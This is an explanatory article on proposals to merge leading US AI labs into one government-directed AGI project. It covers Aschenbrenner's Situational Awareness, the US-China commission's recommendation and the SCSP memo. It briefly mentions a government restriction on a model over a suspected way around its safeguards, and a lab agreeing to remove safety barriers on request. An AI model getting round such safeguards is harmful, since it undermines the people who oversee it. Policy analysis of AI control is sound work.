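# Proposals to merge the leading US AI labs into one national AGI project

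## What would merging the American AI labs mean?

Since 2024, several writers and one commission that reports to the US Congress have called for or predicted a national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and some authors set a higher bar. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. A few private American companies now compete to build both. In the strongest version of the proposal, they would stop competing and develop their most advanced models together under one command, with the government directing the work. The proposal is usually called a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, after the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs.

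The term "national AGI project" could equally describe a very large research budget or a government takeover, and neither would by itself merge the labs.

### The labs and what they own

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains AI models at or near the most capable level yet reached. Although they are called labs, these are commercial businesses, and OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. The research group Epoch AI estimated how much computing power the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025 in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026).

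| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents, with 90% interval) | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent's |
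| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own or its parent's |

The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders have to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between the lab, cloud customers and other uses. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company, formerly called xAI, which SpaceX acquired. News reports still use the old name. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* provides some of the information on who rents.

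The labs rank differently by capability than by compute. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scores models on a composite of nine tests. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, one ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and those two companies held the top five places. Google's best model scored 50, and a Meta model came first on one of the nine tests. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had only the third-largest pool of compute. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic has been adding chips quickly, but it suggests that the labs differ in something besides hardware.

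Of the assets a merger could pool, compute (the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models) is the easiest to count, but two of the five labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of it. Combining those two would mostly combine leases, and whoever ran the merged lab would still have to rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Even all five labs together probably accounted for under half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of that capacity is also already in use. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, and the other half to research and training.

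The labs' researchers are employees and can resign. The labs' algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that let a lab get more capability from the same compute, are partly in code and partly in those researchers' heads.

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished model, and whoever copies them has the model. The risk of theft is one of the stronger reasons to involve the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined foreign state without government help. A merged project could pool the labs' chips, but it couldn't combine their weights in the same way, and Claude and GPT would still be two models. Each belongs to its own model lineage, a series of models that one developer has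 built with its own training methods, data and weights. The project would have to choose a lineage to continue or start a new one.

### Degrees of state involvement

The government can get a great deal of control over a lab without owning it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from mid-2026, treats seizure of a company as the outer edge of a continuum that starts with things like reporting rules. The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the whole range, divides it in two: "hard" nationalization, where the government owns the company outright, and "soft" nationalization, where it takes equity or a share of the wealth. A finer scale is more useful here. Roughly from loosest to tightest:

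1. Purchase contracts. The government buys access to a model, and the seller can refuse terms it dislikes. Anthropic supplied Claude for classified work but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which led to a public confrontation with the Pentagon in early 2026.
2. Voluntary agreements. Companies make promises that no court will enforce. On September 29, 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.
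3. Public-private partnership. Government and companies work on a shared program by contract or agreement, while the companies stay separate and go on competing. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is the main current case.
4. Equity stakes. The state buys shares. It already holds a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 Trump showed interest in stakes in the leading AI labs.
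5. Compulsory orders. The owners keep the company but must do as the government directs. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President prioritize, fund and coordinate industrial production for national defense, to make developers of powerful models report their safety-test results.
6. A joint venture. Rivals hand part of their business to a new company that they own together, with or without the state as a shareholder. No frontier labs have done this with their main models. In rocketry, Boeing and Lockheed Martin did it with their government launch businesses in 2006, and the result was United Launch Alliance.
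7. Full nationalization. The state owns the labs and runs them. This has not happened to any American AI lab, though a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence.

"Super Intelligence" in the Accord's title is now the administration's official term for AI of every kind, not superintelligence in the sense defined above. The Accord asks each company to set up internal controls on its frontier models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. In December, The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that officials had met the signatories and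 set a date for the auditing step.

The order of the scale is only approximate, because a small passive shareholding may give the state less influence than a phone call from the right official. In 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model over a suspected way around its safeguards, without owning any shares in the company. The Cairo Review concludes from this that the fight is now about authority over releases and that ownership is a side issue. That seems right for the question of who controls a lab, but it doesn't address how many labs there are.

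### One command, one lineage

All seven rungs measure how much control the state has, not how many projects there are. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that tentatively opposes centralizing, treats these as separate questions. It argues that the government will very likely want a large role in AGI development for security reasons, but that defense contracts and partnerships could give it that role while several projects continue.

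In these proposals, a merger means bringing rival labs' frontier development under one command. The two tests are whether one organization decides what the labs train and whether only one model lineage remains.

Suppose the Treasury buys 30% of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Each company's executives still plan their own training runs, and a year later there are still three families of models, each trying to beat the other two. The state has climbed to the fourth rung and nothing has merged. (It might later find enough allied shareholders to close two of the three programs. The merger would then date from that vote, and the share purchase would only have made it easier.)

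Suppose instead that three labs with purely private shareholders set up a company together, give it their best chips and staff, stop training frontier models themselves, and sell products built on the one model it produces. The answer to both questions is yes, so this is a merger. It involves no nationalization, because the government owns no shares and gives no orders.

Compulsory orders could have the same result. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the President might use the DPA to make companies accept government contracts and to control the distribution of computing resources, until nobody outside the government's project had enough chips for a frontier training run. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act gives the President that much power in practice.

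The two answers can also differ. A single commander might keep two lineages going as insurance. This is still a merger, though an unfinished one, because the commander can end either lineage at will. Or one lineage might survive because the other labs ran out of money, which would be an ordinary monopoly.

Hybrids are harder to classify, and Forethought sketches two. In one, a central project does only pre-training (the first, general stage of training) and safety testing, and must share models close to its best with private companies, which adapt them and compete to sell the results. Because one organization decides what to pre-train and every product is built on its models, the labs have merged in the most important respect, even though customers would still see rival brands. In the other, the labs stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable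 model. The central body trains no models itself and the labs continue to develop their own, so this is strict regulation of a competitive industry.

### "A Manhattan Project away"

Levin and Maas (2020) gave the first careful statement of the Manhattan Project analogy behind the current proposals, before any of these labs had much money. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, they asked how anyone could tell when AGI was "a Manhattan Project away". They defined AGI strictly, as at least human level in every cognitive domain, and focused on the point at which a large increase in funding starts to help.

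Levin and Maas argue that more money does not always help. In 1932, the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which sub-problems to fund, as physicists did by 1942. Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how readily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. Once the surface area of AGI has grown enough for a huge engineering effort to build it within several years, the field is on what they call the "runway", and a state can "sprint".

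The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in the 2020 economy. The paper sets no exact threshold for the size of a sprint, but describes resources ten to a hundred times those of existing projects, enough to be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". In its account, the essential similarities to the Manhattan Project would be massive funding and strategic urgency. A sprint would not need to gather scientists at a remote site, and could be spread across the country or consist of secret support for private companies.

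That definition doesn't require a merger. A government that quietly funded three rival labs would be running a Manhattan Project in Levin and Maas's sense, but the arrangement would fail both parts of the test above.

They also listed signs that the runway was near, including a clear relation between resources and results, fast feedback from experiments, and the behavior of people with inside knowledge. In 2020, that behavior strongly suggested that the runway was not yet near. They reasoned that Silicon Valley would be investing far more if a sprint could reach AGI, but no AI lab had secured multibillion-dollar annual funding.

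Two companies alone are now spending at an annual rate above the paper's $80 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year. The same 0.4% of today's larger economy would be well over $100 billion, but the two companies' total leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceX. By the paper's reasoning, this spending is evidence that the field has reached the runway, or at least that investors think so. Investors could be wrong. Levin and Maas recall that the Pentagon's research agency misjudged the field's readiness in 1983, when it began a ten-year push toward machine intelligence with a very primitive understanding of what AGI would involve.

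Private spending changes what a national project would be for. In 2020 a state's obvious contribution was a budget that no company could match. Companies now spend on that scale, so the case for a merger has to rest on something else, such as securing the model weights or pooling the labs' chips for one training run. One of the paper's signs also counts somewhat against merging. Levin and Maas say that a sprint is more robust when researchers can try several approaches to the same bottleneck in parallel. Rival labs already do some of this without anyone planning it, while a single project would have to set aside chips and staff for approaches its leaders had not chosen.

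## What does Situational Awareness predict, and how has the prediction fared?

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on where AI was heading, did much to make the merger idea widely known. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published it in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and the fourth chapter, *The Project*, is about what the US government would do once it noticed how AI was progressing. People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, but according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure one, the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essay.

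### From a shock to a secure site

Aschenbrenner predicts that Washington will respond to AI much as it did to Covid in early 2020. He expects years of inattention, then a late, crude and enormous response. At the start of March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP.

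Situational Awareness predicts that AI will make its next shocking jumps in 2025 or 2026. AI will bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving, and some companies will reach a value of $10 trillion. Scientists, executives and officials will gradually come to agree that AGI is close. A first frightening demonstration will help persuade them, perhaps a model that hacks critical systems on its own or helps novices make bioweapons. News that Chinese spies have been inside the American labs might finish convincing them. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington will turn somber, and officials will begin to ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project.

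Situational Awareness predicts that the labs will then "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are in the original), Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a coalition of democracies will form. In this forecast, a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location between late 2026 and 2028. An "intelligence explosion" is under way by 2028 or 2029, with AI systems automating AI research and making a decade's progress in a year, and superintelligence arrives by 2030.

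Situational Awareness predicts that the government will start badly, as it did with the atomic bomb. After Einstein's letter to the President in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. In 1941 the American committee in charge ignored for months a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full-scale effort began only that December. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the forecast harder to test, because a slow government response in 2026 is consistent with it.

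*Situational Awareness* says little about what form the Project would take. It allows for "literal nationalization", with researchers on the military's payroll, but predicts "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The cloud companies, the labs and the government might set up a joint venture through defense contracts or something similar.

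If the labs became rival contractors with separate designs, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, they would keep competing, whereas a joint venture like United Launch Alliance would bring them under one command. Aschenbrenner seems to have the joint venture in mind, since he also writes that the labs will merge and will need a couple of years to build "a functioning merged lab".

In one footnote, Aschenbrenner notes that American companies may make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess an assembled one. By that standard, his version of the Project would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands. In another footnote, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the Project's key officials, because Congress and even the Vice President knew nothing of the Manhattan Project.

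The government would keep the military uses of superintelligence. Once the initial danger had passed, the companies in the consortium and others would develop civilian uses privately. Boeing did something similar when it built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner doesn't say who would decide that the danger had passed, or what would happen in the meantime to products the labs already sell.

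### The five arguments

Aschenbrenner's arguments all start from the premise that superintelligence will be a weapon before it is a product. He writes that the entire American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s, and that a lead of a few months could decide a war. The first task would be defense against threats that don't exist yet: superhuman hackers, engineered pathogens, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy the US nuclear deterrent before anyone used it. If this is even roughly right, whoever builds superintelligence is running the country's most important defense program. Its many peaceful uses don't change that, since nuclear technology had peaceful uses too.

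It follows, for him, that a chief executive shouldn't be in charge. Democracies already have a rule that elected governments control the military, so he regards leaving superintelligence to private companies as the radical proposal. He also makes a good point about coups. Someone who wants to seize power normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Once AI does most of a lab's work, its chief executive no longer needs the staff. The government has old protections against this kind of thing, such as courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, while the labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". That refers to November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and the board took him back within five days, as Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*,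 recounts. (A single project would also give anyone planning a coup just one organization to capture.)

Aschenbrenner thinks the threat of theft is almost enough by itself to justify a national project. Once someone has stolen the weights of a superintelligent model, American labs' precautions matter little, because the outcome depends on what precautions the thief takes. He doubts that any private company could hold off China's intelligence service once stealing the weights became its top priority. The measures he lists would be hard for a company to impose or supply: extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a secure room for handling classified information), limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centers. These measures would not stop a rival from working out the methods for itself. Dubach argues that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek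 caught up this way, using published papers and reverse engineering.

The safety argument for a merger is that competing labs might not dare to slow down, even if they would all prefer to. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "spend some of our lead" on making AI systems controllable, which separate companies could do only by coordinating. He thinks regulation would be too slow, because the dangerous period might be a single year in which the situation changed every week. For example, tests of whether the newest model is trustworthy might come back ambiguous. Delaying the next training run by three months would help, but a report might then arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Someone would have to decide on poor evidence, and he wants that person to be in a serious chain of command. He isn't confident that a government would do this well, but he thinks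 startups would do it worse.

Finally, he argues that the United States would need a clear lead over other countries to get through the period safely, and he wants to lengthen that lead by bringing together the best scientists and "every GPU we can find". He says it would also need two international bargains, which no company could offer or enforce. He models the first on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the weapons against each other. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO allies would join on similar terms. The second resembles Atoms for Peace, the American offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and in return give up their own projects to build it.

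These arguments support state control more than a merger, since the government could command and guard three labs while they kept training separate models. Pooling chips and scientists does require a merger. The safety argument requires a merger only if binding agreements between separate labs would fail. The security argument requires one only if three sets of weights are much harder to guard than one.

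### Forecast or recommendation?

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive". He says the Project will happen whether anyone likes it or not, but he leaves open when it will start, which allies will join and how competent it will be.

Aschenbrenner also wants the Project to happen. He calls it the only sane option and says an earlier start would be better. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, correctly says that he "both calls for and expects" a new Manhattan Project. Dubach goes too far in treating the chapter as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization in American history, since Aschenbrenner allows for nationalization but expects something short of it.

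Frightened officials could fulfill the forecast by merging the labs without considering any of the five arguments, and Congress could do nothing even if the arguments are sound. Aschenbrenner links the forecast to the arguments by assuming that officials who understand the stakes will reason as he does. That assumption can now be partly tested, because officials have seen a good deal since 2024.

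Situational Awareness predicts that the national security state will get heavily involved "in one form or another", which is so broad that it could hardly turn out false. Its more specific prediction, of merged labs, money from Congress and a secure site, is a better test, but Aschenbrenner gives no probabilities even for that. Dubach quotes him as saying that he tries to tell "the modal story", meaning the most likely course of events, so a failed prediction wouldn't show how confident he had been.

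### The timetable in December 2026

| Milestone | Date in the essay | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue above $100 billion a year | 2025–26 | Met for the industry as a whole |
| Models beat PhDs at problem-solving | 2025–26 | Met |
| Companies worth $10 trillion | 2025–26 | Apparently missed |
| A frightening demonstration | Before the alarm in Washington | Arguably met |
| Somber mood in Washington | 2026–27 | Partly met, with a year to run |
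| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027–28 | Not yet due, but well advanced |
| Labs merge, and Congress appropriates trillions | By 2027–28 | Not yet due, with no sign of either |
| Core team moves to a secure site | Late 2026–2028 | Only just due, with no sign of it |
| Intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | 2028–30 | Not yet due |

Assessments of the essay's revenue prediction have quickly gone out of date. In March 2026 Jamie Harris had Claude check the essay's main claims, and he reported in *How did Leopold do* (2026) that revenue was the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the best figure was $60 billion. Anthropic's annual rate had reached $81 billion by October, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu in *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026). Huxiu also reports Aschenbrenner's estimate that AI coding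 alone brings in about $90 billion a year, so the industry's total is almost certainly above $100 billion.

The capability forecasts have done better still. When Aschenbrenner wrote, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was around 60%, and he expected models to master it within a generation or two. Dubach puts Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The forecast for software engineering is for 2027 or 2028, but agents at Anthropic already put in 19 hours of work for every hour that a human researcher works, according to the Tencent writer Xiaojing (2026), in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. The exception is the forecast of a $10 trillion company, since Dubach put Nvidia at $5.2 trillion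 in May.

At least two events could count as the frightening demonstration. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic had planned to expand access from about 50 companies to about 120, according to *AI #166*. The White House apparently feared that those abilities would reach the wrong hands and worried that Anthropic lacked the compute to serve both the government and more customers, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Then, in early December, the government and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to new forms of encryption. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the episode and treats it as a warning that AI will crack things in ways people hadn't considered.

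The prediction that Washington's mood would turn "somber" is harder to grade. The word doesn't describe President Trump's speech to the United Nations in September 2026, in which he rejected any global scheme to control AI and declared that whoever wins AI wins (Merchant, 2026, *How the stories about all-powerful AI are swallowing the world*). In June, the historian Niall Ferguson had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that the races between companies and between the superpowers were both barely controlled, limited only by money and physics.

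The alarm is stronger among the people building the technology. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of the major Western labs signed a statement asking for the US government's help. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, as well as chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This looks like the consensus Aschenbrenner expected, but they want the government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, which is close to the opposite of a national sprint. Support for public ownership has come from the left, in Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which shares Aschenbrenner's premise that AI is a weapon of mass destruction.

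The political steps have barely begun. On May 21, 2026, Dubach found no merger, no trillions from Congress and no coalition of democracies. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep advanced chips and large clusters out of authoritarian countries, but the administration approved 70,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% levy. Stargate, the $500 billion data center plan that The New Atlantis saw as a step toward a Manhattan Project, is a private investment by OpenAI and its partners. Anthropic went public on November 19 (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), which is not an obvious step toward merging with its rivals.

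The contracting half of the forecast is closer to coming true. Dubach lists a $200 million contract between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and Claude was the first AI model cleared for classified networks. Google later agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose and to change or remove safety barriers on request, according to *AI #166*. But these are separate deals with competing suppliers. The labs are becoming defense contractors like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, but they haven't moved toward a joint venture.

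Dubach explains the uneven record by saying that Aschenbrenner forecasts well where he can extend a trend, as with compute or energy use, and badly where the outcome depends on elections and coalitions. That seems right, though the comparison is a little unfair because his deadlines for the political steps also fall later. The Covid analogy may have contributed to the weaker political forecasts. In March 2020 governments saw few alternatives to drastic action. In 2026 the White House was worried about one model and asked one company to hold it back, which was much easier than merging an industry.

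Another assessment, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), grades eight of the essay's major predictions as of June and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to call. The wrong prediction was that open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, would fade. This matters for the Project because a locked-down national lab controls less if good models are freely available outside it.

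### What Aschenbrenner says now

Aschenbrenner now runs a hedge fund named after the essay. In a letter to investors dated November 24, 2026, he forecast "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, two years earlier than in the essay (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence' in 2028*). The letter also reported that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter, after large bets on AI stocks with borrowed money went wrong in July. Xiaojing reports that he expects about three years' worth of AI progress in 2027 and thinks the leading labs' combined annualized revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of that year.

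A New Yorker profile the same month, quoted in Prajan's *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2026), credited Aschenbrenner with several correct predictions, including the scale of spending on AI infrastructure, Chinese spying on AI companies and the troubles of traditional software firms. None of them concerns a merger or a government project.

The Project also seems to be missing from Aschenbrenner's investment plans. Huxiu says he treats it as inevitable but leaves it out of the timetable for his own holdings, and calls this the most obvious gap in his logic. His fund holds about $5 billion of Anthropic. On the essay's schedule, the labs would merge into a defense project in 2027 or 2028, just when he expects them to earn record revenue from customers. He may hope to take his profits before the government steps in, which is how Dubach interprets the fund. Or he may no longer expect the merger on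 that schedule. His revenue forecast for 2027 makes more sense if the labs are still separate companies selling products.

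## What did the US-China commission recommend, and on what evidence?

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put a Manhattan Project for AGI at the top of its annual list of recommendations. The two parties' leaders in the House and the Senate each choose three of the commission's 12 members. According to Commissioner Michael Kuiken in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Congress created the commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor both China and the executive branch. The commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes its report.

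The commission can only advise. It has no authority over companies or agencies, and Congress is free to ignore it.

USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, makes 32 recommendations. The first is that Congress establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report suggests that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and others. It also suggests that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" priority rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

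The contracting authority matters because Congress mostly appropriates money a year at a time, so an agency can't easily promise a company that it will still be a customer in year four. A multiyear contract comes much closer to guaranteeing that, and a company can borrow against it to build a data center.

### What a DX rating does

The rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules for using the Defense Production Act to move government orders up a supplier's queue. Orders rated DX go first, then those rated DO, then unrated orders, which include most commercial ones. With some exceptions, a supplier must accept a rated order on its usual terms, and must delay other customers if it can't otherwise deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so the priority extends down the supply chain. The Act protects the supplier from damages claims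 by customers whose orders are delayed as a result. The Act also grants other powers, some of which might give the government more say in how a lab operates.

The Pentagon reserves the DX rating for programs of the highest national urgency. In 2007 it gave the rating to the mine-resistant trucks that American troops needed in Iraq.

Suppose a factory in Ohio has orders for three large transformers, all due in March, and can finish only one by then. The orders come from a shopping mall, an Army base with a DO rating, and a data center in the AGI program with a DX rating. The data center gets the first transformer and the mall gets the last. The government hasn't taken over the factory, and the factory still charges its normal price.

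However, DX orders don't outrank one another, and when two conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first. If the Pentagon did rate everything in the "ecosystem", OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might all hold the same rating, and it would do little to decide which of them got the next batch of chips. An American rating also doesn't bind foreign factories, and TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan. The rating would probably help more with power equipment and construction materials made in the United States.

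### Contracts with companies

The commissioners called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program, but they didn't propose the single secret organization under one general that the phrase suggests. They named no agency to run the program, no budget and no deadline. They wrote about companies in the plural, and they didn't ask those companies to stop training their own models, share their weights or accept a common command. Multiyear contracts and higher priority with suppliers would leave the labs as separate as before. The proposal is a public-private partnership, with some compulsion aimed mainly at suppliers.

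Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, said much the same to Axios in February 2025. Asked what the project would involve, he said it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies" and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program had also consisted of contracts with industry. That is true, but the Manhattan Project's contractors all worked for a single Army command, and he didn't say whether the AI companies would.

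An administration could follow the recommendation by writing contracts that require the labs to combine their training programs, or by giving five labs a contract each and letting them keep competing. So the commission's vote isn't an endorsement of a merger, although people who favor one can fairly cite it as support for a large national program.

Kuiken also told Axios that he would rather the US government have AGI than the Chinese government. But under the contracts he described, the companies would presumably build it and have it first. The commissioners didn't address who would hold the finished model's weights or decide how to use them.

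### Was China racing?

The United States is in a race to build AGI only if China is trying to build it too. Commissioner Jacob Helberg, also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was doing so. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who published his criticism the day the full report came out, searched it for evidence of this and found none. He counted 793 pages, 344 endnotes and only a handful of mentions of AGI, every one of them in a passage recommending that the United States race to build it.

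The commission mostly found the United States ahead in AI. It judged that America and like-minded countries had the advantage in advanced chips, and that America led in total computing power and AI models. It also found that China was advancing quickly and had several government-led efforts to develop better models, with "mixed" success so far. These findings could justify worrying about whether the American lead would last, but they don't show that China had an AGI project. They are equally consistent with a Chinese government that wanted better factories and weapons.

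China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030. It aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, close to what market analysts were already forecasting. To Lovely, this looked like ordinary industrial policy rather than a bid for AGI, which some forecasters think could make whole economies grow by more than 100% a year. The plan is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted seven years later, and Lovely did not claim that China wasn't racing. He made a much stronger argument that a commission shouldn't call for a wartime-style program without showing its evidence. He recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, although it had four and the United States had dozens.

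He also found technical mistakes. The commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, though they are not evidence about China's intentions.

The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. The commission defined it as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains that would also surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". The first half requires only that a system match people, but the second is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. A program manager whose system met only the first half wouldn't know whether the project had reached its goal.

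Lovely's argument has one gap. The commissioners also receive classified briefings and put some of what they learn in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they couldn't publish.

Kuiken didn't cite secret evidence, however. Axios asked him about DeepSeek, whose R1 model had startled the American industry that January. He said he had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies to warn them. Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said he would be more concerned if the country were "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

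This is an argument for acting before the evidence arrives. It has some force, because governments do hide strategic programs and DeepSeek was a surprise. But DeepSeek revealed how good Chinese models had become, not what Beijing planned to do with them. The same assumption would justify a crash program in almost any field where China might be hiding something. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) used it again to propose a national goal of leading in quantum computing by 2030. It presumed that China was racing to build quantum computers that could break encryption, and was probably concealing its most advanced work. Wrongly assuming that China is racing toward AGI could also do harm, because an American race might persuade it to start one.

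Later evidence has mostly gone against Helberg. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers (Chan 2026). One of the commission's own analysts had reached a similar view a month earlier in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026). She explains that the Chinese term for "general AI" is often translated as AGI, but that officials use it to mean broadly capable AI for purposes such as raising factory productivity. On her account, China expects to lead by spreading AI through its whole economy, without depending on a single breakthrough model.

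Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adopted it because export controls keep it short of chips. The spending figures she cites are consistent with either explanation. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, and China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion, although another estimate for China was $98 billion. The state's priorities also don't fully describe AI development in China, because DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI.

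### A more detailed plan

Two months after the commission's report, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, made a similar proposal in a memo addressed to the President. The memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, is only six pages long but covers organization in much more detail than the commission's recommendation.

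SCSP wanted several parallel "moonshot" programs. It reasoned that AGI, unlike the space race, doesn't depend on hardware alone, so the country could make more than one attempt, and varying them would improve its odds. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, where the government would have ready access and could get permits quickly. A general would run it under the President's AI czar, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine program. A steering committee of scientists and technologists would report directly to the President for six months and get the programs started. SCSP also suggested new government funds for the moonshots and a national infrastructure bank that could lend to AGI projects or buy shares in them.

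The memo also has a military component, unlike the commission's recommendation. SCSP asked the National Security Council to prepare options for destroying, disrupting or delaying AGI systems that other countries had turned into weapons against the United States.

SCSP's proposal was further from a merger of the labs than its talk of Manhattan Projects suggests. The committee would have put the government's own programs under something like a common command, but the labs would have kept training models outside those programs. On nationalization, SCSP said only that the government should clarify its own role and the private sector's.

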